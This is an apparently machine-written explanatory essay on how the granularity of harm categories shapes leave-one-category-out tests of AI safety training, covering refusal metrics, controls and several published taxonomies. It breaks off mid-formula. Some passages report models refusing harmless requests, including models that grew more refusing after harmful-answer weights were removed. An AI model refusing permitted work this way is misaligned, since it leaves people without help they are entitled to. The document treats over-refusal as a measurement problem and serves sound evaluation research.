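# Choosing category granularity for leave-one-category-out safety evaluations

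## What does leaving out a harm category test?

A leave-one-category-out test measures how far an AI model's safety training extends to harms it didn't cover. Researchers take a list of harm categories, such as fraud, hate speech and weapons, train the model on all but one, and measure how it handles requests from the missing category. They repeat this for each category. The list is called a hazard taxonomy, and its granularity ranges from coarse (a few broad categories) to fine (many narrow ones). Granularity affects the result because a model that has never trained on "fraud", but has trained on "cybercrime" and "identity theft", faces an easier test than a model whose training contained no non-violent crime at all.

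### Safety training and familiar harms

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, first learns to continue text from a large body of writing and then learns to follow instructions. At this stage it will help with almost anything, and researchers call it helpful-only. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) made a helpful-only model from Mistral-7B, a small open model. More than 90% of its answers to harmful requests were unsafe.

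Safety training, a further step, should change this. The simplest method is to train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. Preference training uses judgements of the model's own answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Second Key Update*, people rate the answers and the model learns from the ratings. Developers can also add a guard model, a separate classifier that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rates content filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though they need extra computation and some attacks get past them.

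Much of this work is organized by topic. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a method that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Every safety prompt has a category, such as "Privacy" or "Erotic", and each category has its own written specification of what counts as a safe answer. It is therefore unclear whether the model learns one lesson or several separate ones.

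High scores on familiar harms are weak evidence that a model will handle unfamiliar ones safely. Yuan and colleagues gave o3, an earlier OpenAI model, two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model refused the request that sounded malicious and answered the neutral one in full. Because the refusal depended on the wording, a test set of only overtly malicious prompts would have missed this failure.

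Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured a related weakness in classifiers that detect malicious prompts. On new prompts from the data sets used in training, one classifier reached an area under the curve of 0.997, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When Fomin left one whole data set at a time out of training and tested on it, the pooled score fell to 0.912. Accuracy on individual data sets fell by about 1 to 25 points. This is partly because a classifier can learn what prompts from a given source look like (the layout of an e-mail, say) without learning what makes a prompt malicious. Fomin split the data mainly by source rather than by kind of harm, but the same reasoning applies. If the test prompts resemble the training prompts in some irrelevant way, the score will partly reflect that resemblance.

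Averages over categories can also hide large differences between them. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) breaks down by category the harmful responses of three models after direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference training. The models responded harmfully to 8.3% of test prompts about physical harm and 32.6% of those about economic harm. Physical harm made up 12.2% of the training prompts and economic harm 3.4%. A staged version of the training lowered the harmful response rates to 1.9% and 8.2%, but the rate for economic harm was still about four times as high. We would expect this gap if models learned each topic mostly from its own examples, or if economic harm were harder to spot. Only an experiment that changes the training data can distinguish between these explanations.

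### Prompts, topics and harm in general

Suppose a model reliably refuses to write phishing e-mails. It may have memorised particular prompts or close variants of them. It may have learned a rule that applies only to phishing. Or it may have learned a general notion of harm, so that it would refuse any request likely to hurt people, including kinds that no trainer thought of. The model would refuse the phishing prompts in all three cases, so testing it on them can't show which one is true.

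Evaluators usually use a random split. They shuffle all the prompts, train on most of them and test on the rest, so every harm category appears in both the training and test sets. A category split instead puts all prompts from one category in the test set.

| What the model learned | Random split: new prompts, familiar categories | Category split: prompts from the left-out category |
|---|---|---|
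| Particular prompts | Fails | Fails |
| A separate rule for each topic | Passes | Fails |
| A notion of harm shared across topics | Passes | Passes |

A random split can detect memorised prompts, provided that the test set contains no near-copies of training prompts. It can't distinguish topic rules from a shared notion of harm, because a model using either would score perfectly. The category split separates those two, but by itself it doesn't separate topic rules from memorised prompts, which is a reason to run both tests. Real models presumably use some mixture of the three. Some rules are also broader than a single topic but narrower than a general notion of harm. For example, "refuse to help deceive people" would cover fraud and misinformation but not weapons. Whether a model with that rule passes depends on which categories remain in the training data.

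Some researchers have looked inside models for a notion of harm that different categories share. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, collected harmful answers of one kind, such as malware, and found the weights that contributed most to producing them. They set these weights to zero, except any that ordinary tasks needed. Removing around 0.0005 to 0.001% of all weights was enough to reduce harmful answers, and a model altered using only malware answers also became much less able to produce hate speech or instructions for physical harm. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) reports a similar result for probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Probes for many separate kinds of harm lie in a space of very few dimensions.

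So these models contain something general that safety training can act on, but a particular course of training may not have acted on it. Orgad and colleagues studied the production of harmful answers, and found that their altered models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks. Producing harmful answers can therefore be separated from recognising harmful requests, and refusing is different from both, so refusal has to be tested by looking at a model's behaviour.

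### The procedure and its two measures

For a model that answers requests, the test runs as follows.

1. Choose a hazard taxonomy and label every harmful prompt, in both the training set and the test set, with a category from it.
2. Take a model that has had no safety training. Call it M0.
3. Train M0 on the full safety data. Call the result M.
4. Pick a category c, remove its prompts from the training data, and train M0 again with the same recipe. Call the result M∖c, "M without c".
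5. Give all three models the same test prompts from category c, none of which occurs in any training set, and record how often each model refuses.
6. Return to step 4 with the next category.

A taxonomy of eleven categories therefore needs twelve training runs, one for M and one for each omission.

Write R(M, c) for the refusal rate of model M on the test prompts of category c. The exclusion gap is what the model loses on a category when that category is missing from its training:

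exclusion gap = R(M, c) − R(M∖c, c)

The recovered share is the part of full training's improvement that survives the omission, with every rate again taken on category c:

recovered share = (R(M∖c) − R(M0)) / (R(M) − R(M0))

A share near 1 means that training on the other categories produced nearly all of the effect on c, while a share near 0 means that the model needed examples of c itself.

Here is an invented case with 100 test prompts in each of two categories.

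| Refusals out of 100 | M0 | M | M∖c | Exclusion gap | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 10 | 90 | 70 | 20 points | 60/80 = 0.75 |
| Hate speech | 60 | 90 | 70 | 20 points | 10/30 = 0.33 |

The gaps are equal, but training on other harms raised refusals from 10 to 70 for fraud and only from 60 to 70 for hate speech. Reporting the gap alone would hide this difference. The recovered share also has a weakness, because it becomes erratic when full training improves little. If M0 refused 85 prompts, M 90 and M∖c 87, the share would be 0.4, and two refusals more or fewer by M∖c would move it to 0.8 or to zero. It makes sense to print the three refusal rates beside both measures.

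Both measures need M, the model trained on every category, for comparison. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a small test on privacy. Its method uses reference models to pick out the unsafe parts of a fine-tuning data set, and in this test one reference model was trained on harmful examples that excluded privacy. When the fine-tuning data contained harmful privacy examples, the method still preserved safety far better than ordinary fine-tuning did. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use the method, but measuring an exclusion gap would require comparing this result with the same method when the reference model's training includes privacy examples.

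Counting refusals takes some care. A simple method is to search for set phrases. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) uses ten, including "i'm sorry", "i cannot" and "advise against", and counts any response that contains one as a refusal. One of the models in the study by Del Pinal and colleagues learned from an answer that begins "I will not help you ruin a coworker's reputation". That answer contains none of the ten phrases, so the search would count a plain refusal as compliance. If leaving out a category changes how a model phrases its refusals, the exclusion gap will include this kind of error.

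OpenAI's safe-completion training for newer models (Yuan et al.) rewards an answer by the product of its safety and its helpfulness, so the model often does best by giving general, harmless information where an older model would have refused outright. The formulas stay the same for such a model, but R should be the share of safe answers, which is 1 minus the harm rate (the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully).

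The exclusion gap and the recovered share also don't penalize refusing too much. If M and M∖c both refused everything, the gap would be zero and the recovered share 1, which are perfect scores, even though both models would be useless. The evaluator therefore has to test harmless requests as well, preferably ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. Excessive refusal is a real risk. After Orgad and colleagues removed the weights behind harmful answers, their models also refused more harmless questions about financial advice.

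### Training on one category only

A train-on-one-category test reverses the procedure by training a model on a single harm category and testing it on the others. With eleven categories, the model is trained on one kind of harm instead of the ten used in a leave-one-category-out test.

Del Pinal and colleagues used the harder design. They trained the broad models on 500 examples of ordinary helpfulness and 500 safety examples from many categories. For the narrow models, they replaced all 500 safety examples with examples about harassment alone or illegal acts alone, so both kinds of model had the same amount of safety training but differed in its variety. They then tested the harassment models on chemical and biological weapons and the illegal-acts models on misinformation. Because a prompt can belong to two categories, they had two other AI models screen 700 candidate prompts for each narrow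 set. The screening removed two harassment prompts for touching on chemical or biological matters and no illegal-acts prompts for touching on misinformation.

They conclude that any refusal of a weapons prompt by a harassment model reflects generalisation, not memorisation. That seems right insofar as it rules out memorised prompts and a learned rule about weapons. But a general reluctance to answer would produce the same refusals. The 500 helpfulness examples push against such reluctance, though the check on harmless requests is still worth running.

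Success after training on one category is more impressive than success after training on all but one, since so little could have prepared the model for the test. But failure after training on one category is weaker evidence about models in use, because no developer trains on harassment alone. A leave-one-category-out test gives a better estimate of how a broadly trained model will handle the next unforeseen kind of misuse. Some designs fall in between, such as the experiment below, which left out four categories at once.

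### The split and the labels

Granularity can refer to how an evaluator divides the data or to the answers a model is allowed to give. The two are independent, and readers of these studies need to distinguish them, especially for guard models.

Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, trained a guard model that labels prompts only as "safe" or "unsafe". Their data set also sorts unsafe prompts into narrow risk topics. They picked four of these topics at random, removed all the training prompts that belonged to them, and compared the result with a guard model trained on everything. Although the topics were narrow, the guard model only had to decide whether a prompt about, say, fraud was unsafe, without identifying the topic.

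The exclusion gap can also be measured here, using a classification score instead of the refusal rate. Islam and Surdeanu used F1, which balances missed harms against false alarms. On fraud, the score was 89.9 with the topic in training and 88.9 without it, a gap of one point. On copyright violations, it fell from 87.3 to 62.2, a gap of 25 points. They take their results as a sign that the guard model does not depend on memorised topic words. That is plausible for fraud, but much of the performance on copyright evidently depended on having seen the topic.

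Two labels, harmful and harmless, are enough to test whether a guard model has a general notion of harm, however finely the evaluator divides the data into categories. If the model also had to name the category, it would get every prompt from the left-out category wrong, because a classifier cannot output a label that was missing from its training. Even prompts it correctly flagged as harmful under another category would count as errors.

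### Unseen according to whom?

In these experiments, "unseen" means that a category on a particular list was left out of the safety training, and the list was drawn up for another purpose. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* takes its eleven categories from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta, which set out prohibited uses of a product. Yuan and colleagues use their categories to determine which specification applies to a prompt. Neither purpose requires the categories to be equally broad, equally different from one another, or free of overlap.

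An evaluator who removes "fraud" from such a list may leave many requests to cheat people out of money under other headings. The model will also have learned about fraud before its safety training began. The recovered share of 0.75 in the invented example therefore depends on both the model and the list. If the evaluator had also removed "cybercrime" and "identity theft", the share might have been 0.4 for the same model and the same 100 fraud prompts.

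## Where do the harm categories come from, and how fine are they?

Benchmark builders write lists of harms to grade chatbots, companies write them to tell customers which uses are banned, and makers of guard models write them to generate training data. Depending on the list, leaving out one category can remove a single offence or a wide range of crimes.

### A standard list for grading chatbots

MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that includes companies and universities, set out to create a list of hazard categories that the whole industry could use. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* presents the trial version, which had 13 categories but tests for only seven. The developers made 43,090 test prompts from templates and warned readers not to judge real systems by the results. According to the AI Alliance's *MLCommons Taxonomy of Hazards*, the list focused on activities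 that are illegal in most jurisdictions.

Version 1.0 of the benchmark has 12 hazards, which *AILuminate* (2025) sorts into three groups:

- Physical hazards: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons such as nerve gas.
- Nonphysical hazards: nonviolent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate, and privacy.
- Contextual hazards, which are harmful only in some settings: sexual content, and specialized advice on elections, finance, health or law. A company can switch these off if they don't matter for its product.

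MLCommons wanted many organisations to adopt the taxonomy and thought it had to be simple for that, which favours a short list. The 12 hazards differ greatly in breadth. Defamation covers one kind of act, making a false and damaging claim about a living person. Nonviolent crimes has six subcategories: personal crimes such as labour trafficking and threats, financial crimes, property crimes, drug crimes, weapons crimes and cybercrimes. Both hazards have 1,000 prompts in the practice set and another 1,000 in the confidential official set, so the prompt counts don't reflect this difference.

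A hazard can also contain more than one distinct group of prompts. The benchmark's developers used an algorithm to sort the prompts by meaning into 13 clusters and had GPT-4 label each cluster. GPT-4 labeled two of the clusters violent crimes and another two intellectual property.

Specialized advice differs from the other hazards because an answer on a medical, legal, financial or electoral matter breaks the rules if it gives advice without a disclaimer, whether or not the advice is correct. A model can therefore pass by adding one sentence. Training on weapons requests does little to teach it to add that sentence, so if it fails on specialized advice after that category is left out of training, the cause might be how the hazard is defined, not that the model learned a narrow notion of harm.

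MLCommons has kept the same 12 hazards in later releases. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) reports that version 1.1 added French in February 2025. MLCommons's draft jailbreak benchmark, which measures resistance to prompts designed to get around safeguards, also uses these hazards. The stable list makes it easier to compare leave-one-category-out results from different years. It doesn't cover hazards that appear only over long or repeated conversations, and MLCommons gives bias as an example.

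### What companies forbid

The current version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since November 20, has five headings: "Protect people", "Respect privacy", "Keep young people safe", "Empower people", and "Training and developing models". Anthropic's *Usage Policy* groups the prohibitions that apply to every user under 15 headings, including weapons, disinformation, surveillance and sexually explicit content.

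These headings make poor experimental categories. OpenAI's "Protect people" covers the promotion of self-harm, the development of weapons and real-money gambling. Most of the rules under OpenAI's last heading restrict the use of its models to train competing ones, which isn't a kind of harmful content. Anthropic puts plagiarism under the same heading as phishing, and cruelty towards its models under the same heading as the promotion of suicide. These groupings make sense in a contract, where a customer only needs to know that something is forbidden. An evaluator would have to discard some rules and regroup others.

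The policies also change. OpenAI's changelog has 14 entries since February 2021, and a 2022 revision rearranged the rules into categories of applications. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists clearer protections for children and teenagers among the latest changes. Anthropic's current text dates from November 12, 2026, according to *anthropic api usage policy*, a page on ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents. Researchers who take their categories from a policy should give the policy's date.

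Several research benchmarks started from company policies when defining their harm categories. HEx-PHI, a set of harmful instructions, has 11 categories based on the policies of OpenAI and Meta (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *AIR-Bench 2024*). HarmBench has seven, based on four company policies and on research into how people might misuse language models. The companies may have rewritten these policies since, so the benchmarks' categories may not match the current versions.

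The categories OpenAI uses in safety training can be even broader. To test the safe-completion method, Yuan and colleagues sampled about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. They name four broad topics: illicit wrongdoing, erotic content, hate speech, and private or sensitive data. More than half of the prompts concerned illicit wrongdoing, which includes biological risks and cybersecurity.

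That category is so wide because one rule covers all of it. Under OpenAI's revised policy on illicit wrongdoing, an answer is unsafe if it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. The rule applies equally to stealing cars and to growing pathogens, so the developers don't need to separate them. If the training data had the same mix as the test sample, leaving out this category would remove more than half of the safety prompts.

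### Finer categories from laws and policies

Zeng and colleagues objected that many benchmarks take their categories from earlier papers, intuition or common sense. They manually reviewed 8 government regulations, from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 company policies. They sorted the risks they found into four levels, with 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories. Hate speech is one of the 45 third-level categories, and its subcategories include hate speech about age, gender and occupation.

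Results at the finest level show differences that are lost in averages. Zeng and colleagues found that all 22 models they tested refused most requests for hate speech about age, but many seldom refused when the target was gender, occupation or genetic information. Models also refused requests about cutting less often than requests about suicide or eating disorders, although all three belong to the same third-level category. Developers can use such results to decide what to add to the training data.

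At its finest level, AIR-Bench 2024 has 314 categories with about 18 prompts each (5,694 in total), so one changed answer moves a category's refusal rate by more than five percentage points. The prompts in a category also aren't independent, because the benchmark's developers wrote 5 to 10 basic requests per category and then reworded them, once in an uncommon dialect and once with an appeal to authority. An evaluator would have to write many new prompts to run a leave-one-category-out test at this level.

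Zeng and colleagues used the third level when they compared their taxonomy with other benchmarks, because they thought much broader or narrower categories would be hard to match accurately. HEx-PHI covered 23 of the 45 categories, and HarmBench covered 12. SALAD-Bench covered 32; it combines eight earlier public benchmarks and relabels their prompts. The categories that none of the three covered include automated decision-making and non-consensual nudity. If developers build their safety data from lists like these, the data will lack some kinds of harm even before an evaluator removes a category.

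### Categories that exist to build training data

Makers of guard models use some of the finest harm categories, and *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) contains the most explicit argument for them. HaloGuard is a pair of open guard models that classify prompts. Its developers at Astroware AI wrote 46 policies, 29 for harmful requests and 17 for harmless ones, and divided them into 2,940 subcategories. By their count, earlier open guard models have roughly 9 to 14 categories and no subcategories.

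They argue that broad categories make it hard to cover rare harms and to find out why a model fails. Their main argument concerns harmless prompts that look harmful. For every harmful subcategory, they generate harmless prompts with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent. For phishing, the match might be a request for a staff training exercise on spotting fake bank e-mails. If they matched prompts only by a broad category such as cybercrime, a request for malware might be paired with a harmless question about passwords, and a classifier could tell the two apart by topic words alone.

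The smaller HaloGuard model, with 0.8 billion parameters, reached an average F1 of 90.9 on seven benchmarks. It beat every other open guard model in the comparison, including some more than 30 times its size. It is unclear how much the fine categories contributed, because the developers also changed other things, such as the language mix and data quality checks. Generating the same number of examples from the 29 harmful policies alone would help separate these causes. The argument about matching pairs is still persuasive, because a pair can only be as close as its category allows.

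When harmful prompts are paired with matching harmless ones, leaving out a category requires removing both halves of each pair. Suppose the evaluator removes the harmful phishing prompts but keeps their harmless counterparts. The classifier then sees phishing vocabulary only in prompts labeled "safe", and may learn that such prompts are harmless. It would then do worse than a classifier that had never seen the topic, and the exclusion gap would be too large.

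Fine categories are sometimes used to collect data but not to label it. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a data set with 15 harm categories and 55 subcategories for guard models that judge images as well as text. The researchers had language models write ten key phrases and more than 150 scene descriptions for each subcategory. They compared every candidate image with these texts, kept it if the best match was close enough, and labelled it with the matching subcategory's parent category. The guard model was therefore trained to predict only the 15 broad categories. To leave out a single subcategory, an evaluator would first have to recover or recreate the finer labels.

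The size of a subcategory also varies between data sets. Wang and colleagues list eight other data sets of this type, with between 4 and 15 top-level categories. Five of the eight also have subcategories, ranging in number from 9 to 60. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026), a benchmark for models that both interpret and generate images, has 6 categories and 16 subcategories. Leaving out one subcategory of 16 usually removes much more than leaving out one of 60.

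Developers may use fewer categories when examples are scarce. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a small classifier whose developers reduced the 12 AILuminate hazards to seven classes. They merged hazards when one had too little public training data, as with weapons, or when two shared features that a classifier could detect. They combined defamation with hate because both attack an identifiable target, and privacy with intellectual property because both concern information that shouldn't leak.

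The following table compares the main lists. The last column matters because when the evaluator removes one category, an item with several labels can stay in the training data under another.

| List | Categories at each level | Origin | Labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AILuminate* | 3 groups, 12 hazards, with examples of subcategories | Industry working group | One per prompt; a response may violate several |
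| OpenAI, usage policies | 5 headings, with specific rules under each | Terms for customers | A request may break several rules |
| Anthropic, usage policy | 15 headings, with specific rules under each | Terms for customers | A request may break several rules |
| Yuan and colleagues | At least 4 broad topics | OpenAI's internal safety policies | One category per prompt |
| Zeng and colleagues | 4, 16, 45 and 314 | 8 regulations and 16 company policies | Each prompt targets one of the 314 |
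| Wang and colleagues | 15 and 55 | Earlier data sets, research and company policies | One of the 15 per unsafe item |
| *HaloGuard 1.0* | 46 and 2,940 | Rules by the developers | One policy per prompt |

### One phishing message in five taxonomies

Suppose a user asks a model to write an e-mail that appears to come from a bank and sends recipients to a copy of the bank's website, where they type in their account details. Of the five taxonomies below, only Anthropic's mentions phishing by name. In the other four, the definitions suggest which category the request belongs in.

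| Taxonomy | Category of the phishing request | What else the evaluator would remove | Related material that would stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safe-completion topics | Illicit wrongdoing | Hacking, biological risks, other crimes | Requests for private data |
| AILuminate | Nonviolent crimes | Hacking, theft, drug crimes, illegal firearms, threats | Privacy, defamation |
| The seven-class list | Instructions to commit a crime | Instructions for other crimes | Harmful advice, leaks of private information |
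| OpenAI's usage policies | Empower people | Academic dishonesty, election interference | Malicious cyber activity, privacy |
| Anthropic's usage policy | Fraudulent, abusive or predatory practices | Fake identity documents, pyramid schemes, plagiarism | Breaking into computer systems, impersonation in disinformation |

The same phishing prompts would therefore give five different tests. A model trained without OpenAI's "illicit wrongdoing" topic would have seen no requests for help with crime, except any that OpenAI files under other topics. A model trained without Anthropic's fraud heading could still have learned to refuse someone who wants to trick an employee into revealing a password, because Anthropic also prohibits social engineering (manipulating people to gain access) under its heading on computer systems. The second model has an easier task, although researchers could truthfully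 call phishing "unseen" in both experiments.

The choice of level also matters within a single taxonomy. In AILuminate, an evaluator could leave out financial crimes, the subcategory that contains fraud and scams. Cybercrimes, a sibling category (one with the same parent), would remain in training. Leaving out the whole hazard would remove both subcategories, and leaving out all nonphysical hazards would also remove privacy, defamation, hate and intellectual property.

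Even categories with the same name can differ in whether they cover the message. Under AILuminate's definition, a response violates privacy if it contains sensitive personal information, such as a bank account number. The phishing e-mail is meant to obtain such information but contains none, so it isn't a privacy violation. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit attempts to compromise other people's privacy, which fits the e-mail quite well. Removing "privacy" could therefore delete the phishing prompts from a data set labeled with OpenAI's categories but not from one labeled with AILuminate's.

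An evaluator also could not isolate phishing by choosing the narrowest available rule. Anthropic's rule that mentions phishing also covers scams, extortion and malware, and OpenAI's also covers deceit, spam and impersonation. A phishing category would need a finer list or new labelling.

### Translating between lists

Researchers sometimes publish a table that converts one list of harm categories into another. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026) does this for the risks in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the AILuminate hazards. It matches chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks with indiscriminate weapons, which is straightforward. However, it matches cyber offence with intellectual property and privacy. It matches harmful manipulation with nonviolent crimes, the hazard in which AILuminate puts hacking.

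An evaluator who wanted to leave out cyber offence and followed the table would remove prompts about copied works and personal data but keep the prompts about hacking. The model would then be tested on a harm it had trained on. The table may work well enough for organising a benchmark, but leaving out a category requires removing every relevant training prompt.

Merging categories causes a different problem, because the merged label doesn't show which original category a prompt belongs to. The developers of the seven-class classifier can expand each class back into its AILuminate hazards to compare results, a conversion they call "lossy but consistent". Their physical harm class, for example, becomes violence and weapons, but a prompt labeled "physical harm" could belong to either hazard. An evaluator with only the seven labels could therefore leave out violence and weapons together, but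 not weapons alone.

A single project may need such a conversion between its own data sets. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) trained a small guard model for Russian and English that answers only "safe" or "unsafe". To balance the training data and break down the results, they sorted 35,013 unsafe examples into 14 harm categories and another 2,948 into a separate policy category. One of their Russian test sets has 17 categories, each with harmful and harmless versions of a topic, such as drugs and pharmacology. Because the 15 training categories can't match the 17 test categories one to one, an evaluator would have to decide which test categories a training category affects before leaving it out.

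Many lists also draw on the same sources. Wang and colleagues based theirs on an earlier image data set, whose categories drew on SALAD-Bench and on company policies. SALAD-Bench also drew on company policies, those of OpenAI and Meta. If "fraud" appears in all of these lists, later developers may just have copied it from earlier ones. Its recurrence is therefore weak evidence that fraud is a natural category, and even weaker evidence that a language model treats it as one.

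The safest way to compare two experiments is therefore to relabel the prompts. An evaluator can write one definition of phishing, apply it to both training sets, and remove every prompt that fits, regardless of its original category. This takes more work than matching category names, but both models will then be missing the same kind of prompt.

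## How does the size of the left-out category change the result?

A model usually does worse on a left-out category when that category is broad. Leaving out a broad category removes the training examples most like the test prompts and shrinks the training set. Using broad categories also means there are fewer of them to average over, which makes the final figure less precise. These effects occur together in an ordinary leave-one-category-out test, but a few extra training runs can separate most of them.

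### Siblings that stay in training

Take an invented taxonomy of 12 categories with 5 subcategories each. Every subcategory has 100 training prompts, 6,000 in all, and another 100 prompts for testing. Suppose the refusal rate on a subcategory depends only on which related prompts the model trained on:

| What the model trained on | Refusal rate on the subcategory |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the subcategory | 0.98 |
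| The four siblings and the other 11 categories | 0.95 |
| Only the other 11 categories | 0.75 |

Suppose phishing is a subcategory of fraud. An evaluator who leaves out only phishing finds an exclusion gap of 0.98 − 0.95 = 0.03, and could report that the safety training generalises almost perfectly. A second evaluator uses the same training method and the same phishing prompts but leaves out all of fraud. This evaluator finds a gap of 0.98 − 0.75 = 0.23, and could report that the model depends heavily on having seen the topic. The difference of 0.20 comes from training on the other fraud subcategories. A model that has learned to refuse requests for investment scams and fake charities also refuses more phishing requests.

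The recovered share also falls when the siblings are left out of training. If the helpful-only model refuses 10% of phishing prompts, the share falls from 0.85/0.88 = 0.97 to 0.65/0.88 = 0.74.

A general rule about fraud could explain the small gap. Leaving out all of fraud rules out that explanation, so the remaining 0.75 must come from the other categories or from what the model knew before safety training.

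Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) ran tests at both levels in a different field, in *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI*. They studied decoders, models that use a brain scan to reconstruct the picture a person was looking at. The pictures contain objects from 80 categories, such as zebras, grouped into 12 supercategories, such as animals. In one experiment, they removed from the training data every picture containing any member of a supercategory. In another, they removed only the pictures containing a single category, so its siblings (the other categories in its supercategory) stayed. They then measured how often the reconstruction contained the right object. A more lenient measure also accepted a sibling, such as a horse in place of a zebra.

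| Left out | Measure | Score when in training | Score when left out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supercategory | Exact object | 0.411 | 0.087 | 0.324 |
| Single category | Exact object | 0.469 | 0.179 | 0.290 |
| Supercategory | Any member of the supercategory | 0.643 | 0.228 | 0.415 |
| Single category | Any member of the supercategory | 0.650 | 0.505 | 0.145 |

Training on sibling categories changed the gap little on the exact measure but a lot on the lenient one. The comparison is imperfect because the single-category experiment covered 22 categories and excluded people, who form their own supercategory. The pattern still makes sense, because a decoder trained on horses but not on zebras may well respond to a zebra by drawing a horse, which only the lenient measure accepts.

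Refusal rates resemble the lenient measure, because a model that misclassifies a phishing request as another kind of fraud and refuses it still gets full credit. We should therefore expect sibling subcategories to help a great deal in refusal tests, even when the model has learned nothing specific about the missing subcategory.

### The amount of data removed

Leaving out phishing removes 100 of the 6,000 training prompts, while leaving out fraud removes 500. Some of the larger gap could come from training on fewer harmful examples overall.

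When leaving out a category leaves little training data, the amount that remains can matter a lot. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes detectors that watch for a model becoming harmful during fine-tuning. The researchers fitted a separate detector for each of four models and withheld all cases of harmful advice. One detector had only 8 dangerous examples left from other categories, and it missed 31.7% of the dangerous advice cases. The two detectors with 29 examples each missed 5.1% and 6.5%, and the one with 98 missed 1.0%. The four models differ in other ways, so the counts may not explain the whole pattern. Still, an evaluator who saw only the first detector's result might wrongly conclude that nothing learned from the other categories transfers to harmful advice.

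A size-matched control addresses this problem. The evaluator trains another model after removing 500 prompts at random, but takes them from the 11 other categories so that fraud stays complete. The exclusion gap then splits into two parts, with every refusal rate taken on the same fraud prompts:

exclusion gap = (R(M) − R(control)) + (R(control) − R(M∖c))

The first part is the effect of losing data, and the second is the effect of losing the topic. Here are two possible outcomes for the gap of 0.23:

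| R(M) | R(control) | R(M∖c) | Lost data | Lost topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

In the first case, the model needed examples of fraud. In the second, removing almost any 500 prompts would have caused most of the drop in performance, and the developer could perhaps reverse it by adding more examples of other harms.

If the evaluator drew the 500 prompts from the whole training set, about 42 of them would be fraud prompts. The control would then also lose a little of the fraud topic, and the evaluator would wrongly attribute part of the effect of losing that topic to the amount of data.

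Kim and colleagues ran this control for one person's scans, with animals as the missing supercategory. With all 9,000 training pictures, the decoder recovered the right animal at a rate of 0.462. Removing 1,934 pictures without animals left the rate almost unchanged, at 0.456. When they removed the 1,934 pictures with animals instead, it fell to 0.015, so nearly all of the loss came from the missing topic. They also tried adding simulated brain responses to pictures that lacked the missing supercategory, but the average score over all 12 supercategories rose only from 0.080 to 0.088.

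The control becomes impossible when a category makes up more than half of the data. People appeared in 4,636 of the same 9,000 pictures, so there were only 4,364 others to remove. An evaluator could have the same problem with a topic as broad as OpenAI's illicit wrongdoing. The evaluator could first shrink the full training set by keeping only a third of the prompts in the large category, so that there are enough others to match it.

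The sibling contribution of 0.20 needs its own control, because it comes from comparing a model trained on 5,900 prompts with one trained on 5,500. The evaluator can train another model with phishing and 400 random non-fraud prompts removed, which also leaves 5,500. If this model still refuses 95% of phishing prompts, the siblings account for the whole 0.20. If it refuses 90%, they account for 0.15 and the extra data for 0.05.

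Differences in training length can spoil such a comparison. If every model passes over its data three times, a model with less data also gets fewer updates. In an experiment that removed biology articles from a model's training data, *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) avoids this problem by training for the same number of steps on the remaining data. A safety evaluator can do the same, though the remaining prompts will then repeat slightly more often.

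Leaving out a category also affects the variety of the training data. *HaloGuard 1.0* warns that a text generator given a broad instruction tends to repeat a few typical examples, whereas narrow subcategories force it to produce more varied ones. A model may therefore learn less from five hundred fraud prompts written from a single instruction than from five hundred written from five. Random removal also leaves fewer prompts on many topics without eliminating any topic, while leaving out fraud eliminates five subcategories. A stricter control would remove five whole subcategories, each from a different category outside fraud, to match both the number of prompts and the number of missing topics.

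### Distance to the nearest remaining category

The hierarchy in a taxonomy is only a rough guide to which categories resemble one another. *ProHOC* (2025) describes this problem in tieredImageNet, a hierarchy of image classes where analog and digital clocks are siblings but look different, and laptops and computer keyboards look alike but are far apart. Harm taxonomies have similar cases. AILuminate places both cybercrimes and drug crimes under nonviolent crimes, but a request to break into someone's e-mail has more in common with privacy, which is a separate hazard. Leaving out all nonviolent crimes would remove the drug prompts, which probably taught the model little about hacking, and keep the privacy prompts, which may have taught it a fair amount.

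An evaluator can estimate distance from embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes from a text or an image so that similar items get similar numbers. *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream* (2026) uses a simple procedure for image classes. The researchers averaged the embeddings in each class, compared each unseen class with every training class by cosine similarity (1 means that two averages point in the same direction), and kept the highest value. This value tended to be highest when the unseen classes came from the same domain as the training classes. Applied to harms, with e for the average embedding of a category's prompts, the distance is:

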